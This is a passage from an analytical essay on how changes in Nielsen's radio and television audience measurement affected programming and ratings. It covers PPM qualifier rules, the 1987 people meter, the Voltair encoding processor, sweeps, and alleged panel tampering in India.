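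Station-level daily cume rose by about 7 percent over the year. Some people who had never stayed longer than three or four minutes counted as listeners for the first time. The rest of the 14 percent AQH gain came from a similar rise in the time credited to each daily listener (1.14 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 1.07).

The 8 percent is a remainder, so it could conceal some adaptation. If stations had raised their own ratings by 3 percent through better scheduling, the same published figures would imply an underlying decline of about 11 percent. In his Radio Ink column *The 3 Most Important Things with the 3-Minute Rule*, Mike McVay asked Nielsen to rerun all of 2024 under the three-minute rule. A rerun would replace a forecast based on one month with a recount of the whole year, but it still could not distinguish adaptation from a change in the audience.

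To help show whether stations had adapted to the three-minute rule, Nielsen would also have to keep counting under the old five-minute rule. Suppose the three-minute count was 1.24 times the five-minute count in May 2024 and 1.30 times in May 2026. A larger share of the listening would then come from visits that only the new rule credits, as one would expect if stations had rearranged their programs to suit it. But listeners might also have become more restless on their own. Comparing stations that had changed their schedules with stations that hadn't would help to distinguish between these explanations.

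The "hybrid" reports that Nielsen issued through the third quarter of 2025 don't provide this parallel count. The Radio Advertising Bureau's *The Road to Modernization* explains that buyers and sellers often use three-month averages, and for a while these averages combined months counted under different rules. A sudden 24 percent jump enters a three-month average in steps of about 8 points, which can make a recount look like adaptation. In five markets, the ten leading stations' combined morning audience aged 25 to 54 averaged 320,300 in October to December 2024, 340,400 in November to January and 366,100 in December to February. Someone who didn't know about the rule change might have thought the stations were steadily learning to attract more listeners.

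### How a format can grow and lose share

A format's share falls whenever its audience grows more slowly than radio's as a whole. Radio Ink's comparison of the second quarters of 2024 and 2025 shows gains among listeners aged 25 to 54 for all ten groups of formats. The gains ranged from 12.8 percent for urban stations to 36.8 percent for news and talk, with sports at 13.1 percent and rock at 24.7 percent. Suppose a market has an average audience of 100,000, of whom 5,000 are listening to sports. If the total grows by 18 percent, about the middle of the ten gains, and sports grows by 13.1 percent, sports gains 655 listeners but its share drops from 5 percent to 4.8 percent (5,655 of 118,000).

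The new rule probably caused little of the difference between formats. Bouvard found that most formats' shares in January 2025 were within a few tenths of a point of their October shares, and attributed the rise in news listening mainly to a new president and major storms. News and talk stations' cume grew by 14.8 percent, against 4 to 9 percent for the other formats, which suggests they attracted new listeners. The new rule doesn't seem to explain the weak result for urban stations either, because the May 2024 recount raised AQH by 23 percent among Black listeners, almost as much as among listeners overall.

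Sports radio's share then fell between January 2025 and January 2026, by 11 percent among people aged six and over, 12 percent among those aged 18 to 34 and 6 percent among those aged 25 to 54. Nielsen used the three-minute rule in both months, so the switch to that rule cannot have caused the fall. John Mamola, sports editor of Barrett Media, took the fall as a sign that sports stations had failed to adjust to the rule. Failure to adjust could have caused it only if other formats had adjusted better, and he offers no evidence that they had.

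### Did stations rearrange their commercials?

Bouvard, who works for the broadcaster Cumulus and its advertising network Westwood One, argued that the three-minute rule freed stations to replace the usual two long breaks an hour with shorter, more frequent ones. His main evidence was a study of 17.9 million commercial breaks by Nielsen, Media Monitors and Coleman Research. Two-minute breaks kept 99 percent of the audience from before the break, and six-minute breaks kept 85 percent. If those rates held, a station with 12 minutes of commercials an hour would give the average commercial about 16 percent more listeners by replacing two six-minute breaks with six two-minute ones.

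They might not hold, because the study compared different breaks, and stations that run two-minute breaks may have fewer commercials or more loyal listeners. Six breaks also give people six chances to leave. McVay had at first liked the idea of four short breaks but admitted to being "somewhat afraid to try it". After two decades of long breaks, listeners might assume that any commercial was the start of another long break and change stations at once.

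McVay gave two encouraging examples. WMJI in Cleveland launched with four breaks an hour, each two minutes or less, and promised that listeners were never more than two minutes from music. In Seattle, two owners ran two-minute breaks on some of their stations, and Seattle was then the only one of 49 PPM markets where AQH was growing. But WMJI ran only eight minutes of commercials an hour, so it may have done well because it had fewer commercials, and the Seattle experiment didn't last long. McVay suggested that companies try the idea on their weaker stations first.

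Most of the programmers and consultants Barrett Media asked in January 2025 advised waiting. John Shomby, who coaches country stations, thought programmers should give the rule at least six months, and perhaps a year, before considering any action. Mat Mitchell, who ran a station in Minneapolis and St. Paul, expected some stations to keep their schedules so that they could compare results before and after the change. A year later, Mamola reported that "very few, if any" of the sports programmers he had spoken to had changed their schedules or coached their announcers differently. We found no count of breaks in 2025 or 2026 like the one Media Monitors made in 2010, so the only evidence we have is this kind of testimony.

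Even so, the old schedule no longer had a mathematical justification. The next table repeats the earlier calculation under all three rules, again for 12 minutes of commercials an hour. It shows the quarter-hours earned per visit, assuming that as many listeners leave when commercials start as arrive when commercials end.

| Breaks | Five-minute rule | Three-minute rule | One-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
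| Two, :12–:18 and :42–:48 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| Two, :20–:26 and :50–:56 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Four, :06–:09, :21–:24, :36–:39 and :51–:54 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Breaks that straddle the quarter-hour earned 8 percent more under the five-minute rule and earn 23 percent less under the three-minute rule. With breaks at :20 and :50, the music between them runs from :26 to :50, with four minutes in one quarter-hour, fifteen in the next and five in the last. Under the three-minute rule, all three stretches are long enough to earn credit. The music between straddling breaks runs from :18 to :42 and falls in only two quarter-hours, so it can earn credit for at most two.

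Exact timing also matters less. If the :20 break starts a minute early, the average credit from listeners who leave when it begins now rises only slightly, from 1.58 quarter-hours to 1.67, whereas under the old rule it fell by more than half.

The four short breaks earn the least under all three rules, because they give listeners who avoid commercials less music before the next interruption. Short breaks therefore make sense only if they persuade people to stay. If a two-minute break really keeps 99 percent of listeners, few behave like those in the table, and the position of the break hardly matters.

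The table also overstates what a station would gain by moving its break from :15 to :20, because most listeners stay through even a six-minute break, and they earn the station the same credit whenever it airs. A station that moved alone would play commercials while its rivals played music. Sweeting's work on coordination suggests that it could lose listeners as a result, which gives stations a reason to keep the old break times even after the rule that favored those times is gone.

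### The one-minute rule

Nielsen plans to lower the PPM qualifier again, to one minute, starting with the April 2027 survey. In TALKERS's *Nielsen* (2026), Rich Tunkel, managing director of Nielsen Audio, says stations will be able to "take full credit for all of their audiences". A month before the announcement, the Media Rating Council revoked the PPM's accreditation in four markets and denied it in 18 others (Jacobson, 2026, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*).

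Nielsen projects that the one-minute rule will produce about 20 percent more measurable advertising impressions, according to Coats (2026) in *After 3-Minute Lift, Nielsen Moves PPM to One Minute*. If average quarter-hour audience (AQH) rises in proportion and radio keeps losing 8 percent of its audience a year, the first annual comparison will show growth of about 10 percent. Together, the cuts to three minutes and then to one would raise the AQH of an unchanged audience by nearly half (1.24 × 1.20 ≈ 1.49). Barrett Media's *Is Nielsen's One-Minute QH the Next Ratings Sugar Rush for Radio?* (2026) predicted that the growth would last one year, after which the decline would resume from a higher level. Miller had likewise warned that the double-digit gains of 2025 were unlikely to continue in 2026, when both years' figures would use the three-minute rule.

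Stations would have less reason to hold listeners for several minutes on each side of a quarter-hour boundary. A visit from :14 to :16 would count as two quarter-hours, or half an hour of listening, so a station could benefit from announcing a prize or starting a popular song just before the boundary. Once someone had listened for a minute, the rest of that quarter-hour would add nothing to the score, although keeping them listening would still be an easy way to get credit for the next one.

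A shorter minimum would make return visits more valuable. Under the five-minute rule, one 20-minute visit earns 26 credited minutes on average, compared with 32 for two 10-minute visits that don't share a quarter-hour. The figures are 30 and 40 under the three-minute rule, and 34 and 48 under the one-minute rule. The advantage of splitting the same listening in two therefore grows from 23 percent to 41 percent. Barrett Media was already advising rock stations in 2025 that adding visits would raise their ratings more than lengthening them. A one-minute rule would strengthen the case for frequent headlines, traffic reports and contests that give people a reason to come back.

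Advertisers may value this kind of listening less. Nielsen reports impressions by the quarter-hour, so someone who listens from :16 to :17 would count toward the audience of a commercial that plays at :25. Tunkel says the rule will let advertisers "count every available impression", but some of those impressions would come from people who had stopped listening before the commercial began.

It is also unclear whether stations will earn more from the higher numbers. In 2025, McVay had seen no evidence that the increase in AQH had raised advertising rates, and worried that national buyers would treat the additional audience as already paid for. A buyer who spends the same amount on 24 percent more AQH pays 19 percent less per listener.

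## How did television programming respond to new ratings?

In September 1987, Nielsen changed both the instrument and the unit it used for national television ratings, whereas the 2025 change to radio's qualifier kept the same instrument. Until then, Nielsen had combined household meters with mailed diaries that recorded who was watching. The people meter could replace both because Nielsen programmed each of its buttons with a household member's age and sex. The networks could see the results overnight.

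Advertisers already had figures on viewers' age and sex, but these came from diaries. The people meter did not depend on a diary keeper's memory, but it required more work from viewers. In The Christian Science Monitor's *For TV networks, ‘People Meter’ is a profit eater*, an NBC executive complained that the old survey had occupied a family for 13 weeks a year, while the people meter occupied it every day.

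### The first people meter ratings

Nielsen kept the old system running until September 14, 1987, so both systems briefly measured the same programs. The Los Angeles Times' *NO SURPRISES* gave the prime-time ratings for the first night, when each point represented 886,000 households.

| Network | Old system | People meter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 15.0 | 13.4 | −11% |
| ABC | 14.5 | 15.5 | +7% |
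| NBC | 13.0 | 12.5 | −4% |

CBS won the night under one ratings system and ABC won it under the other. The programs were identical, so adaptation cannot explain the difference. Some of it was probably chance, as NBC's research chief, William Rubens, pointed out. In a simple random sample of 2,000 homes, a rating of 15 has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and this comparison involved two samples. But the previous season's tests had also produced lower ratings for most programs other than sports. Young men used the buttons more readily than older people and women, which helped ABC's *Monday Night Football* and hurt CBS, whose audience was older and more female than its rivals'.

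By midseason NBC had lost 4 percent of its prime-time audience, and CBS and ABC had each lost 13 percent. These losses are harder to interpret than the first night's because year-on-year figures also reflect any viewers who really left. David Poltrack, CBS's head of research, said in November that comparable ratings from 13 major markets showed a decline of only 3 percent for CBS. If those big cities were typical, which they may not have been, the change in measurement reduced CBS's ratings by about another 10 percent (0.87 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.90). Poltrack also had an interest in blaming the meter.

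CBS also subscribed to a rival people meter service run by the British company AGB. AGB's figures were 0.9 points higher than Nielsen's for CBS and 0.8 points lower for ABC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Takes First in New Rating System; CBS, ABC Cry Foul* (1987). Each difference was about 6 percent of the network's audience, although the two companies used much the same device. The newspaper corrected the article's headline because ABC had not complained. *The Peoplemeter Wars* (2002) counts AGB among four companies that challenged Nielsen between 1984 and 1999.

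The networks also complained that 33 percent of Nielsen's people meter homes had pay cable, compared with 26 percent of the population. Nielsen put the figures at about 31 percent of its homes and 28 to 30 percent of the population. Even the gap the networks claimed would explain only part of the loss. If pay-cable homes watched the networks half as much as other homes did, the seven-point difference would lower network ratings by about 4 percent.

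### What the networks changed first

The best-documented response concerned prices. Networks sell about two thirds of a season's commercials in advance negotiations called the upfront, which usually end by early July. In 1987 the networks and ad agencies were still haggling later than that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Networks, Ad Agencies Still Battling Over Rates*. NBC was ready to make deals in May but withdrew when new test results showed a sharply smaller audience. It then asked for increases of as much as 30 percent, while CBS and ABC asked for more than 10 percent. Part of the increase was protection against the new meter. Jerome Dominus, who ran sales at CBS, said that if advertisers wanted the networks in a crap game, "they've got to pay for insurance".

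The networks usually guaranteed upfront buyers a certain audience and gave them free commercials, called make-goods, if a program fell short. CBS and ABC had expected to lose 6 or 7 percent of their audience, about half of what they actually lost. A network that promised 94 percent of its old audience and delivered 87 percent would have to run about 8 percent more commercials to make up the difference. The network could otherwise have sold that time later in the season, usually at higher prices.

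Children's television had the largest measured audience losses. Nielsen's new system showed at least 20 percent, and possibly 50 percent, fewer children watching on Saturday mornings. Advertisers had already agreed to pay 15 to 20 percent more for children's programs. An advertiser paying 15 percent more for a 20 percent smaller audience would pay 44 percent more per child, before any free ads given as compensation.

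It is not clear which count of children was wrong. Ray Warren, a sales executive at ABC, doubted that a three-year-old would remember to press a button when leaving the room to play. But a child who forgets is still counted as watching, which makes the rating too high. The rating would be too low if children never signed in, and Brill's Content (1999) notes that Nielsen expected children to start using their own buttons at age two. The old diaries could also have overstated children's viewing if parents guessed when filling them in.

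That winter, the press reported that the networks were disputing the meter and compensating advertisers, but it described no new kind of children's program made to suit the meter. The three networks had good reason to reconsider their cartoons, since Saturday mornings brought them about $150 million in advertising.

### Less patience and younger viewers

Claims about prime-time programming mostly come from people looking back. The Los Angeles Times' *Nielsen ‘people meter’ changed the TV ratings game 25 years ago* says that overnight results made it harder for executives to give a promising show time to find an audience. Set meters could already report household ratings the next day, though the article describes the earlier system as if it had consisted only of diaries. The people meter sped up the information about age and sex. This might have led networks to cancel a show whose household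 rating was respectable but whose viewers were too old, but it can't have been what first led them to cancel shows quickly.

*Networks Finally Say No to Nielsen*, a 1990 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, recalled years of protests by viewers against networks that quickly cancelled inventive series for trailing the competition by a ratings point or two. Counting how many episodes new series lasted before and after 1987 would give much better evidence than either newspaper's recollection.

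The same anniversary article credits the people meter with accelerating a trend among advertisers toward particular groups, such as viewers aged 18 to 49. "Accelerating" is a sensible word because in 1987 Rubens was already describing advertisers as people who compared shows by their ratings and demographics, and CBS knew from the old system that its audience was relatively old. The new meter gave advertisers a continuous measurement of the audiences they already wanted. The article doesn't include advertising rates by age group from before and after the change, which would be needed to find out how much this raised the price of younger viewers.

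### Did the people meter replace family comedies?

TVWeek's *What Happened in 1986 That May Have Ruined TV?* (2013) summarized a claim by Scott Collins of the Los Angeles Times about how programming changed after the people meter. In 1986, just before the meter arrived, the top series was *The Cosby Show*, a comedy about a family. Ten years later, Collins wrote, families had almost vanished from television, and the leading comedies, *Seinfeld*, *Friends* and *Suddenly Susan*, were about single young adults.

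The years in between don't fit this account well. *The Cosby Show* was still the top series in the first two people meter seasons. *Roseanne*, which began in 1988, and *Home Improvement*, which began in 1991, were comedies about families and among the most popular programs of their time. Comedies about single adults did multiply in the 1990s, but comparing two years makes the change look more complete than it was.

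The proposed motive is also incomplete. Most parents of young children are between 18 and 49, so an advertiser paying for viewers of that age values two 35-year-olds watching a family comedy with their children as much as two single 35-year-olds watching *Friends*. The people meter would favor shows about single people only if those shows drew more young adults, or if children who failed to press their buttons lowered the ratings of family shows. Missing children would matter little to an advertiser who wasn't paying to reach them.

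Shows about families did not consistently fare worse in the first-night ratings either. The largest loss, 17 percent, went to *Newhart*, about a couple who run an inn. *ALF*, about a family with an alien in the house, lost 9 percent, and the family drama *A Year in the Life* lost 1 percent. These figures come from single episodes, mostly summer reruns, so a small effect is still possible.

The growth of cable is a strong rival explanation. The three networks had more than 95 percent of prime-time viewing until the late 1970s, according to Lumen Learning's *Issues and Trends in the Television Industry*. The advertising buyer Stephen Fajen estimated that they had lost about one share point a year since 1978, nine years before the people meter arrived. Macmillan's *Cable Threatens Broadcasting* reports that 46 percent of homes had cable by 1985. As children and other groups got their own channels,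 a network had less to gain from a program meant for the whole household, whichever meter Nielsen used.

Remote controls spread during the same period and made it easier to switch away from a slow program. That could explain faster openings and shorter title sequences, but it has little to do with whether the characters have children. One TVWeek reader pointed to the end of federal rules that had limited networks' ownership of the shows they broadcast, which gave networks a new reason to prefer some producers' programs over others.

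The people meter may well have contributed to the shift by making young adult audiences easier to sell to advertisers. Collins's comparison doesn't separate the meter's influence from cable's, however, and family comedies flourished after 1987, which is evidence against the stronger claim that the meter drove family shows off the air.

### Specialized channels

The people meter may have affected which channels existed more than which comedies the networks chose. *Power to the People (Meter)* (Barnes and Thomson, 1994) examines the link between audience measurement technology and media specialization, the growth of outlets that each serve a narrow audience. A channel for teenagers can charge extra for its audience only if advertisers believe that teenagers are watching, which a household meter cannot show.

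According to Zornow, Howard Shimmel, who worked at Nielsen and later in research at MTV Networks, recalled that the effect of the national switch varied greatly by target audience and type of program. So some specialized channels could have gained from it while the large networks lost.

Two facts count against giving the people meter most of the credit. CNN, ESPN and MTV were all on the air by 1981, before Nielsen had a national people meter service. The meter also helps little when the panel is small. A channel with an average rating of 0.3 would have had about seven of the 2,300 homes in Nielsen's 1987 sample, too few to divide reliably by age and sex, compared with about 60 of the 20,000 homes in its panel by 2012. Larger panels may have helped small channels as much as the people meter did, but even with larger panels, Napoli found that many of the more than 500 American television networks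 had ratings too small for Nielsen to report.

Specialization went further than some scholars expected. In *The Future of the Mass Audience*, Neuman (1991) forecast modest fragmentation. By the summer of 1997, basic cable channels together had a larger prime-time audience than the broadcast networks.

### Other countries

Countries adopted people meters at different times, which could in principle help separate the effect of the device from that of cable. Bourdon and Méadel (2015) compare France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Ratings as Politics. Television Audience Measurement and the State*, and trace the people meter to Europe around 1984 or 1985.

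New ratings systems tended to arrive with new competitors, which makes their effect on programming hard to isolate. France set up its ratings company, Médiamétrie, in 1985, just as it was creating two private channels. Israel had to replace its public broadcaster's audience research when a private channel arrived in 1993. If French or Israeli programs changed afterwards, commercial competition would explain the change at least as well as the ratings. Bourdon and Méadel study how governments use and supervise ratings, and deliberately leave aside the effects of ratings.

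Their history suggests that the American incentives were unusual. The United States is the only one of the four countries where a private firm has always controlled national measurement. In Britain, broadcasters and advertisers jointly commission the ratings, and the BBC, which carries no advertising, long measured how much viewers liked programs as well as how many watched. Public broadcasters still want high ratings to justify their existence, but a broadcaster that wants ratings for this purpose has less reason than a network selling commercials to prefer a 30-year-old viewer to a 70-year-old.

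In parts of Europe, higher ratings also bring obligations. A British channel with more than 1 percent of the audience has to provide sign language, and a French channel with more than 2.5 percent has to subtitle all its programs. A channel near one of these thresholds could have a reason to avoid growing, although Bourdon and Méadel give no example of one that did.

Israel made a change similar to the American one of 1987. Its communications minister forced the ratings board to replace household figures with individual ones, arguing that the household figures exaggerated audiences. Comparing Israeli schedules before and after that decision would test the American story better than studying the arrival of the first people meters, because the private channel was already two decades old by the time of the decision.

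### Counting the audience for commercials

Advertisers care more about who sees the commercials than about who watches the program. When viewers had to leave the room to skip a commercial, the program's rating was an acceptable estimate of the commercial audience. Digital recorders made that estimate less reliable by letting viewers fast-forward, and Nielsen proposed reporting the audience for the minutes that contained commercials.

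Pew Research Center's *Nielsen Starts Watching the Ad Watchers* (2006) reports that the large broadcast networks and advertising agencies agreed to take part in the trial, but ESPN, MTV, Discovery, Turner Broadcasting and several other cable companies refused. Cable channels tended to run more commercials in longer breaks, so they expected to lose more viewers under the new count. In public they objected to the method, which could not yet tell national commercials from local ones and sometimes counted a minute that belonged to two programs. Nielsen postponed the first release. Trading on commercial minutes began in 2007, with ratings that included recordings played back within three days.

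The commercial-minute rating greatly increased the reward for keeping viewers through a break. Suppose a half-hour program has 22 minutes of content and 8 minutes of commercials, and 85 percent of the audience stays for the commercials. If the network raises that to 95 percent, perhaps with shorter breaks, a rating that averages all 30 minutes rises by about 3 percent, while the commercial-minute rating rises by about 12 percent.

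A network therefore had a reason to shorten its breaks or to put something entertaining inside them. But shorter breaks left it less time to sell. A channel that cut its breaks from eight minutes to seven would need 14 percent more viewers per commercial minute to sell the same total audience. The 10-point improvement in the example would be slightly less than that.

Pew documented a dispute and a set of expectations. The prediction that cable would lose more viewers during commercials concerns the new audience count and gives little indication of how cable channels would respond. To establish whether channels responded, researchers would have to compare the length and placement of commercial breaks before and after 2007, as Media Monitors did for radio in 2010, preferably on channels that differed in how much they depended on the new rating.

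### Big Data + Panel

Nielsen's current national method partly returns to counting sets, because data from set-top boxes and smart televisions show only what was on the screen. In *Who's Really Watching?* (Slater-Robins, 2026), Smriti Sharma of Comscore, a rival measurement company, gives the example of a smart television that is on for three hours. The viewer might be one 25-year-old or a family of four, or there might be no viewer because the owner is making dinner. Nielsen uses its panel to help work out who was watching.

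So a model assigns the viewers' ages for most households in the data. Nielsen's changes on August 31, 2026 included correcting this model's skew toward older residents. Before that, a network whose audience appeared to be aging could have commissioned programs for younger viewers in response to an error in the model.

Most forecasts about the method have concerned sports. Front Office Sports' *The Future of TV Ratings Is Here* predicted in 2025 that the method would produce a sizable increase in sports ratings. NFL ratings did rise afterward, but this was mainly evidence about how viewers were counted. A network would be responding to the method if, for example, it bought more sports rights because of the new figures. Even a rise in spending would be hard to attribute to Nielsen, because networks had long paid heavily for sports, as few other programs still drew large live audiences.

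Networks have a strong incentive to respond. The Current estimates that Nielsen controls 80 to 90 percent of the national market for ratings used in advertising deals, and advertisers committed about $18 billion in the 2025 upfront. So far, though, the documented reactions resemble those of 1987. Executives complained to Nielsen about the measurement in June 2025, and the large agencies renewed their contracts with the company in July.

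The metric has also kept changing. In February 2026, after the Media Rating Council demanded corrections, Nielsen adopted an independent estimate of the viewing technology in American homes and improved its representation of Spanish-speaking households. It delayed changes to modeling and weighting until August 31 because customers wanted more time and more data on the likely effects. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026) confirmed that the service kept its accreditation and would return to its usual annual audits.

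A comparison of the 2025 and 2026 seasons will therefore reflect at least two changes in how Nielsen counts viewers, as well as any changes the networks made. Nielsen may change its method again. It has proposed a "synthetic panel" that would combine its own panel with streaming platforms' records, according to MediaPost's *When You're A STAR, Nielsen Lets You Synthesize Your Own Ratings* (2026). A network planning a series now has to guess how Nielsen will count the audience when the series airs.

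## When do producers work on the measurement instead of the content?

A station can raise its rating without broadcasting anything its listeners would like better. It can make its signal easier for the meter to detect, or get the measurer to count its strongest programs and leave out its weakest. It can also press the measurer to change the metric itself to one that gives it a higher score. Better detection and selective counting raise the score under the existing metric, just as better programs do, so readers can't tell from a published rating which of them a station used.

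### The Voltair processor

The PPM can credit a station only for audio that carries its code, and some audio carries very little. The encoder uses a technique called masking, which hides its tones beneath louder sounds at similar frequencies so that listeners won't notice them. In Radio World's *Taking a Closer Look at PPM*, Cornelius Gould of the Telos Alliance, a maker of radio equipment, compared the code to a needle in a haystack. During silence, the encoder adds no code because there is no sound to hide it.

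Gould's colleague Barry Blesser explained that in a typical system of this kind, a tone has to last about 400 milliseconds to be detected cleanly. At 100 milliseconds it is hard to identify, and below 25 no equipment can decode it. Tones are harder to detect in speech because speech consists of short bursts of sound. Neither engineer had inside knowledge of Nielsen's design, and both worked for a company that sold a remedy.

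Stations had already tried to help the meter detect their code by playing music under announcers' voices, adding reverb and adjusting the tone of their audio. They were mostly guessing, because they couldn't tell whether any of it worked. Missed codes also cast doubt on one of the lessons programmers drew from the PPM. If the minute-by-minute figures that managers showed their announcers dropped during a joke, people might have changed stations, or they might have stayed while the meter missed the code.

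In early 2015 Telos began selling the Voltair, a $15,000 processor that showed how well a station's audio was carrying the code and strengthened the tones when they were getting too weak. By June, stations had installed nearly 600 of them, worth about $9 million at list price, according to *Explaining Voltair Success with the Big Lie(s)* (Blesser, 2015).

Numeris, the Canadian ratings organization, banned the Voltair because it thought it unfair for only some stations to use it. Jacobson reports in *Nielsen Audio Says No To Telos Alliance's Voltair Processor* that Nielsen told clients in July 2015 that it would not support the device, which could make the codes audible. But Venta notes in *Nielsen Rejects Support Of Voltair* that Nielsen did not order stations to stop using it and only asked them to respect the integrity of the ratings.

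### Real listeners or an advantage over rivals?

Blesser argued that the Voltair recovered real listeners. The system's designers had made the code's tones very quiet to keep people from hearing them. If someone carried a meter away from a radio on a beach, the meter might lose the code after two feet, while the program remained audible for 20. On this account, the device only raised weak codes to the level of those in well-encoded audio.

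Nielsen's Matt O'Grady told Radio World that stations were sometimes getting credit for "unintelligible listening". The company had found that the Voltair helped mainly where background noise was at least as loud as the program, and that it affected individual minutes more than quarter-hours. Nielsen said it was "inconclusive" whether the additional codes represented true listening. O'Grady declined to publish the test data.

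The beach experiment could have settled much of this. If the meter still detected the code after people could no longer hear the program, the Voltair was causing it to count people who weren't hearing the program as listeners. Blesser called for a public test with independent scientists but did not report results from one.

A station that bought a processor gained an advantage over its rivals even if every listener it added to its count was real. Suppose two stations each have 1,000 listeners and the meters detect 870 of them. If one station buys a processor and the meters now detect all 1,000, its count is correct, but its share of the two stations' measured audience rises from 50 to 53.5 percent. If the other station also buys one, each has a 50 percent share again and has spent $15,000. A station could therefore correct an error in its own rating while making the comparison with its rivals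 less accurate.

### Nielsen strengthens the codes for everyone

Nielsen responded with enhanced CBET, a software update to its encoding technology. According to Radio World's *Radio Show*, the company ran the old and new codes in parallel at 19 stations in Washington and Baltimore. Enhanced encoding raised AQH by 15 percent, and in about 40 percent of cases the rating gained at least a tenth of a point. Geoff Steadman, president of the Telos division that made the Voltair, said the update "kind of sounds like a Voltair." Nielsen's chief engineer, Arun Ramaswamy, said every client would get the same improvement and stations could not adjust it.

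The national rollout began in November 2015. Ramaswamy and Kelly (2016), in *Audio's Growing Ratings and Enhanced Encoding*, reported that nearly 3,000 stations, accounting for 80 percent of the minutes the PPM measured, had upgraded, and that AQH was 13 percent higher than in the previous February. A 15 percent gain on 80 percent of listening would by itself raise AQH by about 12 percent. The recount can therefore explain nearly all the growth, leaving little to attribute to better programs or a larger audience.

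If the new figures were right, the old encoding missed about 13 percent of the listening that the new one detected (0.15 ÷ 1.15). Radio World noted that Nielsen did not discuss what the gains implied about the accuracy of its earlier ratings. Spanish-language, urban and spoken-word stations all gained more than average. Some of the stations that had complained most about the PPM may therefore have been losing credit because their audio encoded badly, though a year-on-year comparison cannot rule out changes in the panel or in what people listened to.

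Telos continued to sell the Voltair and reported that it still raised ratings after the upgrade.

| Comparison | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced encoding against original, field tests | 15% in AQH | Nielsen |
| February 2016 against February 2015, PPM markets | 13% in AQH | Nielsen |
| Voltair on against off, an FM talk and music station | 7.8% in quarter-hours | Telos, the seller |
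| Voltair on against off, an AM news and talk station | 10.3% in quarter-hours | Telos, the seller |
| Voltair on against off, five stations | 5% to 9% | Telos, the seller |

The two single-station results come from Telos Alliance's *Voltair Still Gives You a Ratings Advantage* (2016). Each station switches the device on and off in different quarter-hours, which is a sensible design because it compares the station with itself over the same weeks and the same panel. But Telos Alliance's *Voltair Overview* describes its five stations as "favorite examples" out of dozens, which makes the typical gain impossible to judge. In another test, stations tried three settings, and the best was the middle setting for a pop station and the highest for two others. Picking the best of several noisy results for each station exaggerates the benefit. No test of this kind can distinguish real listeners from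 phantom ones, since both raise the meter count.

Making a station easier to detect can make it sound worse. A columnist for Radio & Television Business Report complained in 2016 that some stations had turned the Voltair up so far that songs sounded as if they had been recorded in a tin can. Telos made a similar complaint about Nielsen's enhanced encoding, but Nielsen denied it.

### Choosing what and when to measure

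For decades, Nielsen measured most local television markets with diaries in only four months of the year (November, February, May and July). The industry calls these periods sweeps. Local stations used the results to set advertising prices for the following months, so networks and stations saved their most attractive programs for the sweeps to improve their figures.

ABC, for example, gave viewers a quiz show they liked, *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, but timed it for the sweeps, the weeks when ratings counted most. The show was a hit during a short run in August 1999. ABC then held it back until November and showed it nightly for two weeks of the sweeps, which the network won. Regular weekly episodes began only in January.

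Suppose a station normally has a rating of 10 and can afford eight weeks of special programs that raise it to 13. Over 52 weeks its true average is about 10.5, no matter when the specials air. If it airs them all during the 16 weeks of sweeps, its measured average is 11.5. An advertiser who buys time in an ordinary week at that rating pays for 15 percent more viewers than the station delivers. If every station does the same, their ranking may not change, but sweeps ratings no longer represent the rest of the year. Year-round metering removes this incentive, at least for local ratings.

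A network can also keep a weak night out of its average by changing a program's name. Nielsen averages the episodes that a network lists under the same title. In July 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that NBC had listed its evening newscast as "NBC Nitely News" on the Friday before Memorial Day, when many viewers were away. The misspelling made Nielsen's system treat the broadcast as a separate program. ABC and CBS had done the same with their newscasts, and NBC described retitling as standard industry practice.

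The gain for any one week is small. If a newscast draws 8 million viewers on four nights and 6.5 million on Friday, leaving out Friday raises the average from 7.7 million to 8 million, or about 4 percent. That could still change which network leads in a close race. Retitling takes almost no effort, and advertisers can still look up the audience for the individual broadcast. When all three networks do it, their gains mostly cancel out. AI developers can make a similar choice about which models to enter on a leaderboard.

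### Manipulating the panel in India

In October 2020, Mumbai police announced that they were investigating claims that television channels had paid households in the national ratings panel to leave their sets tuned to particular channels. The Broadcast Audience Research Council, which produces India's television ratings, had meters in roughly 44,000 homes. If 44 of those homes, or 0.1 percent, watched a news channel, bribing ten more would raise its rating by 23 percent and cost far less than attracting a million viewers.

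Republic TV, the best-known channel the police named, denied the accusation. In 2024 a court allowed the state to withdraw the case, so no trial tested the evidence. The affair shows how vulnerable a small panel is to tampering, but it doesn't establish that Republic TV manipulated its ratings.

A week after the police announcement, the ratings council stopped publishing figures for individual news channels. The suspension was initially set for about three months but lasted until March 2022. The ratings returned as four-week rolling averages, which make brief manipulation less rewarding.

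Critics had blamed weekly ratings for sensational news, so the 17 months without them were a chance to see whether channels would become less sensational. At least one episode suggests they did not. In October 2021, a year into the suspension, Indian news channels gave saturation coverage to the arrest of Aryan Khan, the son of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, in a drugs case. The authorities later dropped the case against him. One story is weak evidence about a whole industry, and channels still wanted advertisers and online viewers and knew that the ratings would probably come back. Measuring how much time the channels gave to crime, celebrities and shouting matches before, during and after the suspension would be a much better test.

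### Who was undercounted?

Campaigns against a new measurement method usually mix a complaint about accuracy with a commercial interest. In 2004, when Nielsen was about to replace New York's diaries with local people meters, a coalition called Don't Count Us Out argued that the new system undercounted Black and Hispanic viewers. News Corporation, the owner of Fox, paid for much of the campaign. It also owned a New York station that broadcast several comedies with Black casts and stood to lose from the new ratings. The complaint could still have been correct, but News Corporation would have had a reason to object even if the sample had been perfect.

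Congressional committees and the Federal Trade Commission looked into the dispute. According to *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009), no committee asked for changes to the accreditation process, and the commission wrote a supportive letter. Ivie runs the Media Rating Council, whose bylaws, as revised in June 2005, forbid members to fund public campaigns meant to influence survey participation. Telling people the ratings are biased could make them less willing to join the panel, which would make the sample worse.

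The argument over the PPM followed a similar course. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing transcript, *Will Arbitron's Personal People Meter Silence Minority Owned Radio Stations?* (2010), lists Univision, Spanish Broadcasting System and an association of Black-owned broadcasters among the members of the PPM Coalition. Univision's head of research, Ceril Shagrin, testified that each Black panelist in Atlanta represented 10,000 people. At that weight, two panelists would account for a station's entire average audience of 20,000 Black listeners.

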